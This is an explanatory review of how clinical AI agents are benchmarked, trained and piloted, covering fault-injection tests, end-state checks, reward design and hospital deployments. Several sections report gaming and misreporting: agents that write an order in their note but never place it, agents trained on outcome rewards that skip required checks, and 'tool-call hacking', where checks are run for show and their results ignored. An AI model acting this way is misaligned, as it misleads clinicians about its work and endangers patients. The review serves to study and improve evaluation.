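If an agent behaves differently each time it runs, a difference between runs can still be due to chance. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each without changing anything. With the model's randomness setting at 0.7, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. Much of this variation was not visible in the score, because the benchmark failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks.

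With randomness switched off, runs on the same set-up repeated exactly. A fault experiment therefore needs this setting or many repeats of each run.

### Six faults and a hidden standard

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, planted faults in 255 tasks from MedAgentBench, mostly with randomness off. Sixty of the tasks require a change to the chart. MedToolFault is the test, and MedGuard is a program that tries to repair the damage. Each agent faced 806 faulted runs:

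| Fault | What the agent meets | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects a search term, although its documentation lists one that works. | 152 |
| Temporary failure | The server reports that it is unavailable. | 255 |
| Stale evidence | A search returns an outdated value. | 71 |
| Wrong patient | A search returns another patient's records. | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary value conflicts with the final one. | 104 |
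| Unclear write | An order times out. The server has saved it in half of the runs. | 120 |

Zhan and colleagues grade each run against conditions that they call contracts and hide from the agent. The evidence must belong to the right patient and have the right code, status and time. The run must also make the required change to the chart and no forbidden one, such as a duplicate, an unnecessary order or an order for another patient. A run is a "safe success" if

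$$Y = \mathbf{1}[A \wedge S \wedge \neg U]$$

equals 1, where $A$ means that the answer is correct, $S$ that the chart contains the required changes, and $U$ that the agent made a forbidden change. An agent that omits an order fails on $S$ but not on $U$.

The researchers assigned the faults in advance and counted every assigned run, including runs in which the agent never made the affected call. If they had dropped those runs, each agent's score would have covered a different set of tasks.

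They tested eight open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B ran both with and without its reasoning mode, which makes nine configurations. The configurations failed in 32% to 68% of the faulted runs, counting only tasks that each had solved without a fault.

### One order and one timeout

Suppose an agent orders the 10 mg tablet from the first section's example and the request times out. It either sends the order again or leaves it, and then reports "done". If a second attempt always succeeds, four outcomes are possible:

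| Server saved the first order | Agent sent it again | Orders in the chart | Final-answer check | Check for the required order | Check for forbidden changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| No | Yes | 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Yes | No | 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The final-answer check passes all four, and only a search for surplus orders catches the duplicate.

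Reading the trajectory can also miss a duplicate order. If an order request times out and the retry succeeds, the log looks the same whether the chart now holds one order or two. To find out, an auditor has to query the chart after the run, which is called an end-state check.

The original MedAgentBench has no such check for orders because it never sends them to its server. It only checks that the request is readable and returns a success message to the agent. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 189 requests for tests or referrals in their runs and found none of them on the server afterwards. Some orders used an address that the server would have rejected, but the agent still got a success message.

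MedGuard sits between the agent and its tools. Before it passes on an order, it lists the equivalent orders already in the chart, and after a timeout it lists them again. If exactly one new order has appeared, MedGuard treats the order as saved. If none has appeared, it sends the order once more. If several have appeared, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

MedGuard also verifies searches. It fetches the data again from the authoritative source, follows any further pages of results, and checks the patient and the code. It keeps only final or corrected values. When the server rejects a search term, MedGuard looks up the right one in the documentation. It retries failed searches a limited number of times.

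In the 60 runs where the server had saved the order before the timeout, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode created five duplicate orders on its own. When ordinary software retried every failed call, the number rose to 51. With MedGuard, none of the nine configurations created any duplicates. But an agent can avoid duplicates by ordering nothing. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini created none even without MedGuard, although they performed poorly overall.

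The method assumes that a saved order is visible at once and that nobody else is writing to the chart. When Zhan and colleagues hid the saved order from the next search, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 runs. When another user placed an equivalent order at the same time, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard and in three without it. Several people may write to a hospital chart at once, so comparing lists is an unreliable safeguard. Giving each order a unique number would be more reliable, because the server could then recognise a repeat.

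### What MedGuard repaired and what it broke

The first three result columns below show safe success. The last counts forbidden changes in the 202 faulted runs on tasks that required a change to the chart.

| Model | No fault | Fault | Fault with MedGuard | Runs with a forbidden change, without and with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 → 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 → 48 |
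| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 → 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 → 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 → 174 |

MedGuard raised safe success under faults by 14 to 47 percentage points on the tasks that a configuration could already solve. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode gained the most. But forbidden changes became more common in at least four of the nine configurations, including that one, possibly because an agent that gets past a fault goes on to place an order, and a weak agent often places the wrong one.

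Two further experiments show why neither kind of score is enough. In one, the agents had to act on data from a different source. With MedGuard, Qwen3.5's forbidden changes fell from 12 to zero in 435 runs, but its safe successes also fell, from 481 to 297 in 732 runs. Counting only forbidden changes would not have revealed this drop in successes. It happened because MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent kept repeating invalid requests and never placed the order.

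The other experiment varied the task conditions so that placing an order was right in some runs and wrong in others. MedGuard raised Ministral's safe success by 23 points, but in the runs that needed an order, forbidden changes rose from 172 to 307 out of 504. Since the agent had not become better at placing required orders, the gain must have come from tasks where it was right to order nothing. Neither an overall success rate nor answer accuracy would show this.

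Telling the agent what to check explains only part of MedGuard's gains. When Zhan and colleagues gave Ministral a checklist instead, its safe success rate under faults rose from 49% to 60%, compared with 79% with MedGuard. The checklist didn't help Qwen3.5. But on 100 read-only questions from FHIR-AgentBench, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist.

Part of MedGuard's benefit may also come from how the experiment introduced faults. Almost a third of the faults were temporary failures, which occur only once, so MedGuard's own preliminary search can trigger the failure before the agent makes its call. When the researchers made the failure occur on the agent's call instead, GPT-OSS-20B did 2.8 points worse with MedGuard than without it.

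The failure rates also apply only once a fault has occurred. Zhan and colleagues chose the faults and their frequency, so a hospital would need its own error logs to estimate how often its agents would fail. The record system was simulated, and no clinician assessed what would have happened to a patient. A "forbidden change" is one that breaks the benchmark's rules, which may mean anything from a harmless, unnecessary test to a double dose. Some may not be mistakes, since a valid order written in a different code can break the strict rules.

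### An order in the note but not in the chart

An agent can also fail to place an order when every tool works. PhysicianBench, which plants no faults, can detect this with its end-state checks. When Liu and colleagues compared the errors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, most of the failures to carry out an action were what they call an output gap, in which the agent wrote the right action in its note but never created the order. A doctor who read the note would think the agent had placed the order.

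One sample task from Liu and colleagues shows how far such checks reach. A patient whose adrenal glands produce too little cortisol complains of fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent has to pass six checkpoints:

- It retrieves the cause, the current doses and the recent results.
- It recognises that the present dose of hydrocortisone is low.
- It proposes a specific new dose.
- It creates a referral to cardiology.
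- It plans for the case that the symptoms persist.
- It writes a complete note without unsafe advice.

The task has six checkpoints. Code verifies the referral in the chart, an LLM judge grades four others, and code and a language model together grade the retrieval. In the run published with the task, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six.

A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. In the results published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks (46.3%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (31.7%) and Opus 4.7 (29.3%). The best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.0%. Newer models may do better.

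On average, 50% of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning and 19% concerned actions. In the two models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, the reasoning was rarely plainly wrong and more often left out something the rubric required, such as a dose or a monitoring plan. The low scores therefore don't mean that most runs were dangerous. Actions made up a similar share of failures in strong and weak models, between 14% and 21%, which suggests that better medical reasoning alone won't make the chart match the note.

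### Questions the chart cannot answer

Sometimes the tools and the chart are sound, but the records can't answer the question. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) took questions that MIMIC-IV can answer and changed one condition in each so that the records no longer supported any answer. They describe this as a test of noisy records, although they didn't alter any records. The agent, which searches by writing database code, should then reply "NULL" and have the evidence to justify it.

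A changed question may ask about a record that doesn't exist, a value that is missing or different from what the question assumes, or a combination that never occurred. In one example, the agent must find the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium first rose above 6.0. The patient received 10 units at 9 a.m., but the high potassium result came at 10 a.m. and no insulin followed. An agent that reports the 10 units has found a real dose that doesn't answer the question.

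The test set has 1,008 pairs. On average, the seven larger models answered 62.2% of the original questions correctly but handled only 37.9% of the changed ones. Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.4% and 83.4% on the original questions, but 37.1% and 58.4% on the changed ones.

Comparing scores within a pair isn't quite fair, because the two versions are graded by different standards. For an original question, the software only compares the answer with the reference. For a changed one, an LLM judge must also find evidence in the tool results that justifies the abstention. GPT-5.4 scored 78.3% on the original questions and 55.8% on the changed ones. It would have scored about 64% on the changed ones if every "NULL" had counted as correct, so the stricter standard explains more than a third of its drop. The standard explains almost none of Kimi's drop.

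The stricter standard is also the most useful part of the design because it changes how the models rank. GPT-4.1 replied "NULL" to 80.6% of the changed questions, the most of the seven models, so a final-answer check would have ranked it first. But it had evidence for only 35.3% of those replies, so it scored 28.5% under the stricter standard and ranked fifth.

About a quarter of the changed questions ask for a statistic on a group with only one to four members, which the agent's instructions require it to withhold. GPT-5.4 handled 21.5% of these correctly, compared with 72.1% when the group was empty. This part of the drop comes from agents breaking a reporting rule, not from overlooking missing evidence. On questions about a single patient, GPT-5.4's score still fell from 88.5% to 65.5%.

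To find out where runs went wrong, Qiao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the errors in 12,096 runs by six models. It used four categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Clinical interpretation | The agent confuses two laboratory tests. |
| Query logic | The agent uses the wrong admission or the wrong order of events. |
| Tool use | The agent repeats a search that cannot succeed. |
| Answer reporting | The agent finds a required result but leaves it out. |

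About half of the errors in GPT-5.4's own runs were in interpretation or query logic. One question was about the dose at a patient's second insulin entry and was worded as if a nurse had given it. The chart listed a dose given at 12:31, a dose not given at 18:32 and a dose given at 23:18. GPT-5.4 retrieved all three entries without a tool error, but it skipped the 18:32 entry and reported the two units given at 23:18.

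Training improved scores much more than instructions did. Adding an instruction to check the evidence shifted the seven larger models' scores on the changed questions by between −0.5 and +6.1 points. The much smaller Qwen3-14B first learned from successful runs by stronger models, then practised with a reward for each success. Its score rose from 12.1% to 70.4% on the original questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on the changed ones, where it overtook all seven. It did about as well on question types that Qiao and colleagues had kept out of its training. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller, for example from 6.8% to 9.0% on a set of complex chart questions.

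The mix of training examples was crucial. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, each version of the model learned from 1,000 successful runs:

| Training examples | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| Changed questions only | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| Half of each | 30.1% | 29.4% |

The model trained only on changed questions had apparently learned to abstain whatever the chart contained. It would have looked like the most careful of the three models on a test with only unanswerable questions.

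### Errors that the agent repaired

GPT-5.4 also labelled errors in runs that ended with a correct answer. Under Qiao and colleagues' rules, an error counts as corrected only if a later step visibly fixes it or the agent retracts it. A correct final answer isn't enough, because the agent may have been lucky or the error may not have affected the answer. If nobody can tell whether the agent fixed an error, the label is "unclear".

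The published shares combine corrected and uncorrected errors, so they don't show how often a run succeeded because an error was corrected. GPT-5.4 also labelled its own runs, and the study's human reviewers checked the questions but not these labels.

The distinction between errors an agent corrects and errors it never notices is still worth making. Suppose an agent opens the wrong admission, notices that the dates don't fit and searches again. The wrong data never reaches the answer or the chart. If an auditor deducts as much for this as for an unnoticed error, the agent gets no credit for checking its work. Training on such scores might even teach it to stop checking. Qiao and colleagues avoided this when they chose example runs for training. They kept runs in which the agent recovered from a tool error, but rejected those in which the same code failed three times in a row.

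An agent can repeat a search without harm, but correcting a wrong order comes too late if someone has already acted on it. In the earlier example, the pharmacy dispensed the 20 mg tablets before the agent replaced the order, yet even an end-state check would find a correct chart. Zhan and colleagues therefore record temporary forbidden changes separately from those that remained at the end of the run. An auditor should also keep a separate count of errors that the agent repaired before they caused harm, because it may not notice the same mistake next time.

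## Agents trained only on the final answer

Developers use scores to train agents as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many cases, and training makes the choices from high-scoring runs more likely. Qiao and colleagues used this method to improve their small model. If the score depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess scores as high as a careful investigation. If each question also lowers the score, the guess scores higher. Training on final answers alone can therefore cause process errors that a final-answer check doesn't detect.

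### When a guess earns more than a check

Suppose an agent decides whether to renew a patient's prescription for a tablet. Renewal is safe for 95 of 100 patients, and the other five have weak kidneys or take a drug that interacts with the tablet. Checking both the kidney test and the medication list always reveals the problem. The agent scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and it loses 0.03 for each check because checks take time.

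An agent that renews every tablet unseen earns 0.95 on average. An agent that makes both checks is always right but earns only 0.94, so training on this reward favours the one that never looks. A bonus for each required check changes the order:

| Strategy | Outcome reward only | With a bonus of 0.02 per check | With a bonus of 0.05 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew without checking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
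| Check and act on the results | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Check, ignore the results and renew | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The careful strategy is the best one with either bonus. But the larger bonus exceeds the penalty for a check, so an agent gains by running checks even if it hasn't learned to use the results.

The developer could also leave out the bonus and lower the reward for mistakes. If a wrong renewal earned −1, renewing every tablet would earn 0.90, and checking would earn more than that from the outcome reward alone.

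### Simulated patients with a price on each question

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained agents on simulated patients. Each patient has a hidden condition and a set of findings that are either present or absent. The agent asks about one finding at a time, then commits to an action.

In the diagnosis task, patients have chest or abdominal pain. The agent can ask about 18 findings and choose among five actions, from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In refill triage, it can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function or dehydration, before it approves, changes, denies or escalates a request for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In a third task, it chooses the dose of a blood thinner.

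The outcome reward is

$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

where $U(\mu, a)$ is the value of action $a$ for a patient with hidden condition $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions. Murphy and Saenz set these values by hand, without validation by clinicians. The reward is subtler than a right-or-wrong check, because an action that suits a low-risk patient can score badly for a high-risk one.

The dense reward adds credit for information:

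$$R_{\text{train}} = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

Here the entropy $H_t$ measures the uncertainty about the patient's condition that remains after question $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much credit the agent gets for reducing it. This credit applies only in training, and Murphy and Saenz test every agent on the outcome reward alone.

The ideal strategy can be calculated because all the simulator's probabilities are known. In diagnosis, this strategy asks 3.9 questions on average and earns 0.161 more reward than the best fixed action. The outcome reward therefore doesn't favour blind guessing here.

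Murphy and Saenz used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to train MedGemma-4B, a much smaller relative of the MedGemma model in the hospital-stay study. The model attempted each case eight times and received a reward for each run. Training then made it more likely to repeat choices from runs that beat the average reward for that case's eight runs, and less likely to repeat choices from the others.

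In testing, each agent ran 12 times on each of 60 new cases. A case has "support" if at least one of the 12 runs earns a reward within 0.03 of the ideal strategy's. This measure doesn't show whether the agent had evidence for its action. Murphy and Saenz check for evidence separately, by counting questions and auditing the runs for faults such as acting too early or escalating without the necessary findings.

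### A better average from fewer questions

These are the diagnosis results. The two trained rows are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Average value | High-risk value | High-risk support | Moderate-risk support | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| Dense reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.1 |

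Outcome training raised the average value by 0.034. About 60% of that gain (0.02) came from the agent asking roughly 0.7 fewer questions per case rather than from better decisions.

In one high-risk case, the ideal strategy asks four questions, chooses emergency treatment and earns 0.83. After outcome training, the agent most often (6 of 12 runs) asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17.

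The evidence on high-risk patients is very limited, since the test set contained only two. The fall in support from 0.50 to 0.33 means one of the three training runs lost one case. Murphy and Saenz call the fall illustrative and put more weight on the 35 moderate-risk cases, where the dense reward clearly did better than the outcome reward.

The dense reward only partly fixed the problem. Agents trained with it still asked fewer questions than the untrained model and about half as many as the ideal strategy. On high-risk patients, they did no better than the untrained model.

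### Why easy cases teach an agent to skip checks

The way GRPO compares runs may explain why the agent learned to ask less when asking pays. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, give a common form of the training signal for run $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all runs on the same case. In the renewal example, suppose four of eight runs make both checks and four make none. If the patient is healthy, all eight runs decide correctly. The runs that checked earn 0.94 and get a signal of −1, while the others earn 1.00 and get +1. If the patient has weak kidneys, the runs that checked still earn 0.94 but the others earn 0, so the signals are reversed.

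Each patient therefore has equal influence on training, but there are 19 safe renewals for every unsafe one. A harsher penalty for a wrong renewal wouldn't change this, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks it to −1 again, so the remedy that worked in theory could fail in training. This explanation is possible but not established, because real groups rarely split so evenly and Murphy and Saenz's software may scale rewards differently.

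### One good run in twelve

The refill triage model was first trained to imitate 800 example runs, then trained further with a reward. The test set had seven high-risk cases, and each row comes from a single training run.

| Stage | Average value | High-risk value | High-risk support | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 0.00 | 2.2 |
| After imitation | 0.318 | 0.195 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
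| Then outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| Then dense reward | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

After outcome training, the agent asked fewer than half as many questions as before, and its value on high-risk patients fell below the untrained model's. Support stayed at 1.00 throughout. The dense reward delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Early in training, the agent trained with the dense reward still had a high-risk value of 0.205, while the outcome-trained agent's had already dropped to −0.007.

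Support hides the decline because it needs only one good run. If a share $p$ of the runs on a case is good and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one good run in 12 is

$$1 - (1-p)^{12}$$

If 90% of an agent's runs are good, the chance of at least one good run in 12 is practically 100%. If only 30% are good, the chance is still 98.6%. A patient gets one run, so the risk of a bad one rises from 10% to 70% while the score barely changes.

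The measure also depends on rewards rather than evidence. In the high-risk diagnosis case above, a run that guessed "emergency treatment" after one question would have earned 0.92, more than the ideal strategy, so it would presumably count as support.

Murphy and Saenz found a starker example when they trained a diagnosis agent on example runs with most of the emergencies removed. On 14 high-risk cases, the agent had perfect support but an average value of −0.285. Further training with the dense reward raised the average value to 0.092 but cut support to 0.14. The agent avoided the worst outcomes more often but rarely matched the ideal strategy.

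High-risk value can also be misleading. In the blood-thinner task, outcome training raised it from 0.396 to 0.627 for patients at high risk of clots, even though the agent asked only one question in 91% of runs. The agent had learned to treat aggressively on little information, which suits patients who are likely to form clots but endangers those who are likely to bleed.

### Poor process without a question cost

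Removing the penalty for asking questions doesn't reliably make agents ask more of them. In *PCQC*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an agent with a reward for the correct diagnosis and no penalty for questions. The agent went from 1.46 questions per case to 2.25, and its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.7%. But ATPO, another method with no penalty for questions, reduced them to 1.16 per case with about the same accuracy.

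Li and colleagues got their best result by giving credit to individual questions. At selected points in a training dialogue, the model proposed four questions, and a simulated patient answered all of them from the full case record. A second model then scored how strongly each answer supported the correct diagnosis. The resulting agent reached 63.1% with an average of 1.51 questions, so asking more questions isn't always a sign of a better process.

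Lee and colleagues studied a different task, in which an agent sends articles to specialist sub-agents and decides how strongly published research links a gene to a disease. Training on the final answer alone raised accuracy from 19.5% to 73.2%, but the agent's process scored only 0.392 out of 1 for agreement with the experts' process. When half of the reward depended on sending the right articles to the right sub-agents, the process score rose to 0.520 and accuracy to 75.0%. This reward required experts' records of which evidence mattered.

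An agent may also ask questions and make little use of the answers. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, tested this by replacing every patient reply with "Unknown":

| Agent | Accuracy with real replies | Accuracy with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.25% | 30.50% |
| Trained on outcomes | 61.00% | 55.50% |

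Without replies, the trained agent lost about half as much as the untrained one, so its lead grew from about 20 points to 25. This suggests that it had mainly learned to guess better from the opening description. Zou and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that uses answers badly gains little from good questions, so training doesn't reinforce them, and without good questions the agent gets little practice in using answers.

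### Checks for show

Rewarding an agent for performing checks is also risky, because it may learn to perform them and ignore the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and describes it in general research agents, which can run searches without using what they find. A clinical agent could likewise open the kidney test result, receive the reward and renew the prescription regardless of the result. A trajectory audit that only confirms that the required checks took place would pass this run.

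Agents can similarly exploit process scores based on style. Early in training, the agent in *Doctor-R1* (2025) repeated empathetic statements, which raised its empathy score but gave the patient little information.

Murphy and Saenz don't test whether their agents use the answers. They never alter a finding to see whether the action changes. Their dense reward credits a finding as soon as it reduces uncertainty, before the agent has decided anything, and they acknowledge that it also credits findings that wouldn't change the treatment.

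The problem may be visible in the blood-thinner results. A typical useful question reduces the entropy by about 0.33. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that adds 0.033 to the reward, just above the penalty for asking, and the agent asked 2.7 questions, close to the ideal 2.8. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it adds 0.066, more than twice the penalty, and the agent asked 4.1. With the penalties added back, the decisions alone scored 0.03 for the $\lambda = 0.2$ agent and 0.06 for the untrained model. The trained agent gathered more information but made slightly worse decisions, although a single training run on a small test set can't establish why.

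In diagnosis, however, a variant with separate training for gathering information and making decisions probably did use some of the answers it received. By the end of training, it asked 5.0 questions per case, more than the ideal strategy, but its decisions scored 0.45 before deductions for questions, compared with 0.33 for the untrained model.

Other rewards discourage guessing without rewarding each question. *DoC* (2026) describes one that penalises a diagnosis made too early in the conversation, even if it is correct. An agent then gains nothing from an early lucky guess, but it could still wait until the penalty no longer applies and ignore what was said in the meantime.

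Ma and colleagues reward the use of evidence directly. During training, they replace passages that the agent has cited as helpful with unrelated text, and they reward the agent if it then becomes less confident that the material is helpful. A clinical version could swap a normal kidney result for a dangerous one and reward the agent only if it stops the renewal.

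## Agents in use in hospitals and clinics

The agents described so far worked on simulated patients, exam cases or old records. Hospitals use agents mostly for office work. Early in 2026, technology executives at four US health systems described their agents to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade magazine. At Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals, an agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT support tickets in five months, and others answered staff questions and rescheduled appointments. Northwestern Medicine used agents for administration, coding and documentation support, but an executive there said high-stakes clinical work was "still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth, in Arizona, used agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but only in the departments where it had first tried them.

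In a McKinsey survey, 51% of respondents said their healthcare organisation was pursuing proofs of concept with agents, and only 1% said theirs had no plans for them. Product names can make clinical use look more advanced than it is, because a hospital could truthfully report using a "clinical AI agent" even if the software makes no treatment decisions. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* describes a product that takes spoken commands, finds and summarises information in the chart, and helps nurses record their work.

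Later reports show some movement towards patient care. In October 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still ruled out some uses of AI. In December, however, Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina was extending a voice agent on its nurse triage phone line to all eight of its locations. A pilot had cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026) in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. That share measures the nurses' workload, and it would also fall if the agent delayed callers who needed a nurse at once. To know whether the agent was safe, the hospital would have to follow up the calls that did not go directly to nurses.

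A short review by Ardic (2026) found few studies of agents in routine care. Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief, a drafting tool, is one exception.

### A discharge summary drafted overnight

A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. MedAgentBrief drafts the account of the stay from the physicians' notes. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe three steps:

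1. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note.
2. It works through the other progress notes in order of date, adds what it considers important and tags each new statement with its source.
3. It checks the draft for claims that the notes don't support, and the software then turns the tags into citations.

MedAgentBrief is a borderline case of a clinical agent because the model selects what to include but follows a fixed order of steps.

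Before the pilot, Grolleau and colleagues tested the method on the notes of 30 patients. Physicians chose three facts per patient that a good summary must contain. GPT-4o's summaries contained 48% of these facts when it received all the notes at once and 65% with the three steps. Omissions were more common than contradictions in every system tested. The design may partly explain this, because the third step looks for unsupported statements but no step checks the finished draft for missing facts.

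The pilot ran for ten weeks in 2025, on a 24-bed unit with eleven physicians. Every night the system, now running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a new draft discharge summary for each patient. The physicians received the drafts by email in the morning and could edit or ignore them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* summarises the results, which the Stanford team published in *JAMA Network Open*. The system produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of the discharge summaries (57%).

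Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 drafts had no potential for harm even if left unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. They reported no severe harm.

The 100 drafts were not a random sample. Physicians rated 40% of the drafts they had used but only 7% of those they hadn't. If they rejected some drafts for being bad, the worst drafts are probably underrepresented. The sample is also small. If 3% of all drafts could cause severe harm, even a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

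Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) explains that the draft rated as moderately harmful correctly noted a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment. It also left out that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor reading it might have thought the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers concluded that the draft posed no risk.

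The omission could have arisen at several points. The first draft might have lacked the completed course because neither of its two source notes mentioned it. The model might then have read the right note in the second step but left the detail out as unimportant, or added it and wrongly deleted it in the third. It may also be that no physician had written it down. Each fault needs a different repair, but the physicians judged only the finished text, so their feedback can't show which one occurred. Someone could have found out by comparing the intermediate drafts with the notes, if the hospital had kept those drafts.

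According to the study, physicians could identify the omissions when they reviewed the drafts, and the omissions didn't alter immediate decisions. But the study could count only omissions that a physician had identified, so it couldn't detect any that physicians missed.

Physicians who meet a complex patient shortly before discharge gain the most from a draft, but they are also the least likely to notice what it leaves out. April Liang, a co-author who treats hospital patients at Stanford, found the drafts especially helpful for such patients when they had been in hospital for a long time. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which she hadn't been fully aware of and which mattered for the follow-up.

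The physicians' impressions of time saved were also unreliable. Nearly a third thought they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the chart software's logs showed a saving of about three minutes at best, which was not statistically significant. The researchers could correct this impression because the software records time, but it keeps no comparable record of omissions.

Physicians' own summaries also have faults, which the pilot did not measure. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study of another system, physicians revised summaries of 100 admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text other physicians wrote. Omissions in a quarter of drafts may therefore be no worse than normal practice.

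An agent that drafts one type of document well may do worse on another. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* describes an agent that drafts emergency discharge summaries and pre-anaesthesia assessments. The assessments scored lower for safety than the summaries, and in 33 of 200 ratings (16.5%), reviewers judged that an assessment would worsen decisions.

Stanford kept MedAgentBrief in use for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 in favor of a similar tool from its record system's supplier. The pilot's safety results don't apply to the new tool, and the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate such products.

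### Finding a problem and fixing it

Stanford's physicians mostly judged each draft as a whole. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), a clinician graded every problem a model reported and the action it proposed. The records came from general practices and hospitals in the north-west of England, but the study was retrospective and none of the advice reached a patient. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, read each patient's coded history once and wrote its review without tools, so it was not an agent.

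The sample deliberately included many patients with risky prescriptions. Of the 277 whose records were usable, 206 had a problem that called for action:

| Result | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients with a problem** | 206 | |
| Model reported that there was a problem | 206 | 100% |
| It also identified every problem correctly | 121 | 58.7% |
| It also proposed the right action | 71 | 34.5% |
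| **Patients without a problem** | 71 | |
| Model correctly reported none | 59 | 83.1% |

A check that asked only whether the patient had a problem would have scored the model at 95.7%. The model's review was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 who needed no action. For another 135 patients, the model correctly identified that there was a problem but was wrong about what it was or what to do. These mistakes were visible in the model's output, so a stricter answer check would have caught them without access to the trajectory.

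Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures into five categories:

| Category | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information is missing | 51 | The model advised withholding methotrexate, which interacted with a painkiller, without asking the specialist. The patient's serious illness could have returned. |
| Guideline doesn't suit the patient | 49 | A frail 80-year-old had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model advised restarting all of them. |
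| Misunderstanding of normal practice | 30 | A patient took ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg to reach a dose of 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplication and advised stopping one. |
| Factual error | 25 | The model claimed that a brand of angina medicine contained clopidogrel, a different drug. |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | The model advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing the dose gradually. |

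Looking up drug facts would have prevented at most the 25 factual errors, or 14% of the total. The other failures depended more on context, such as the goals of a patient's care, and the records lacked the free-text notes that might have provided it. Normand and colleagues recommend that agents request more information, but many of the agents described in earlier sections had access to the right evidence and didn't look for it or use it.

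Some of the overconfidence may come from the instructions. They required the model to propose a specific action that resolved the problem, and did not allow a specialist referral on its own. But in the methotrexate case, the clinician wanted specialist advice. The instructions can't explain the ramipril error, because they included the fact that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose.

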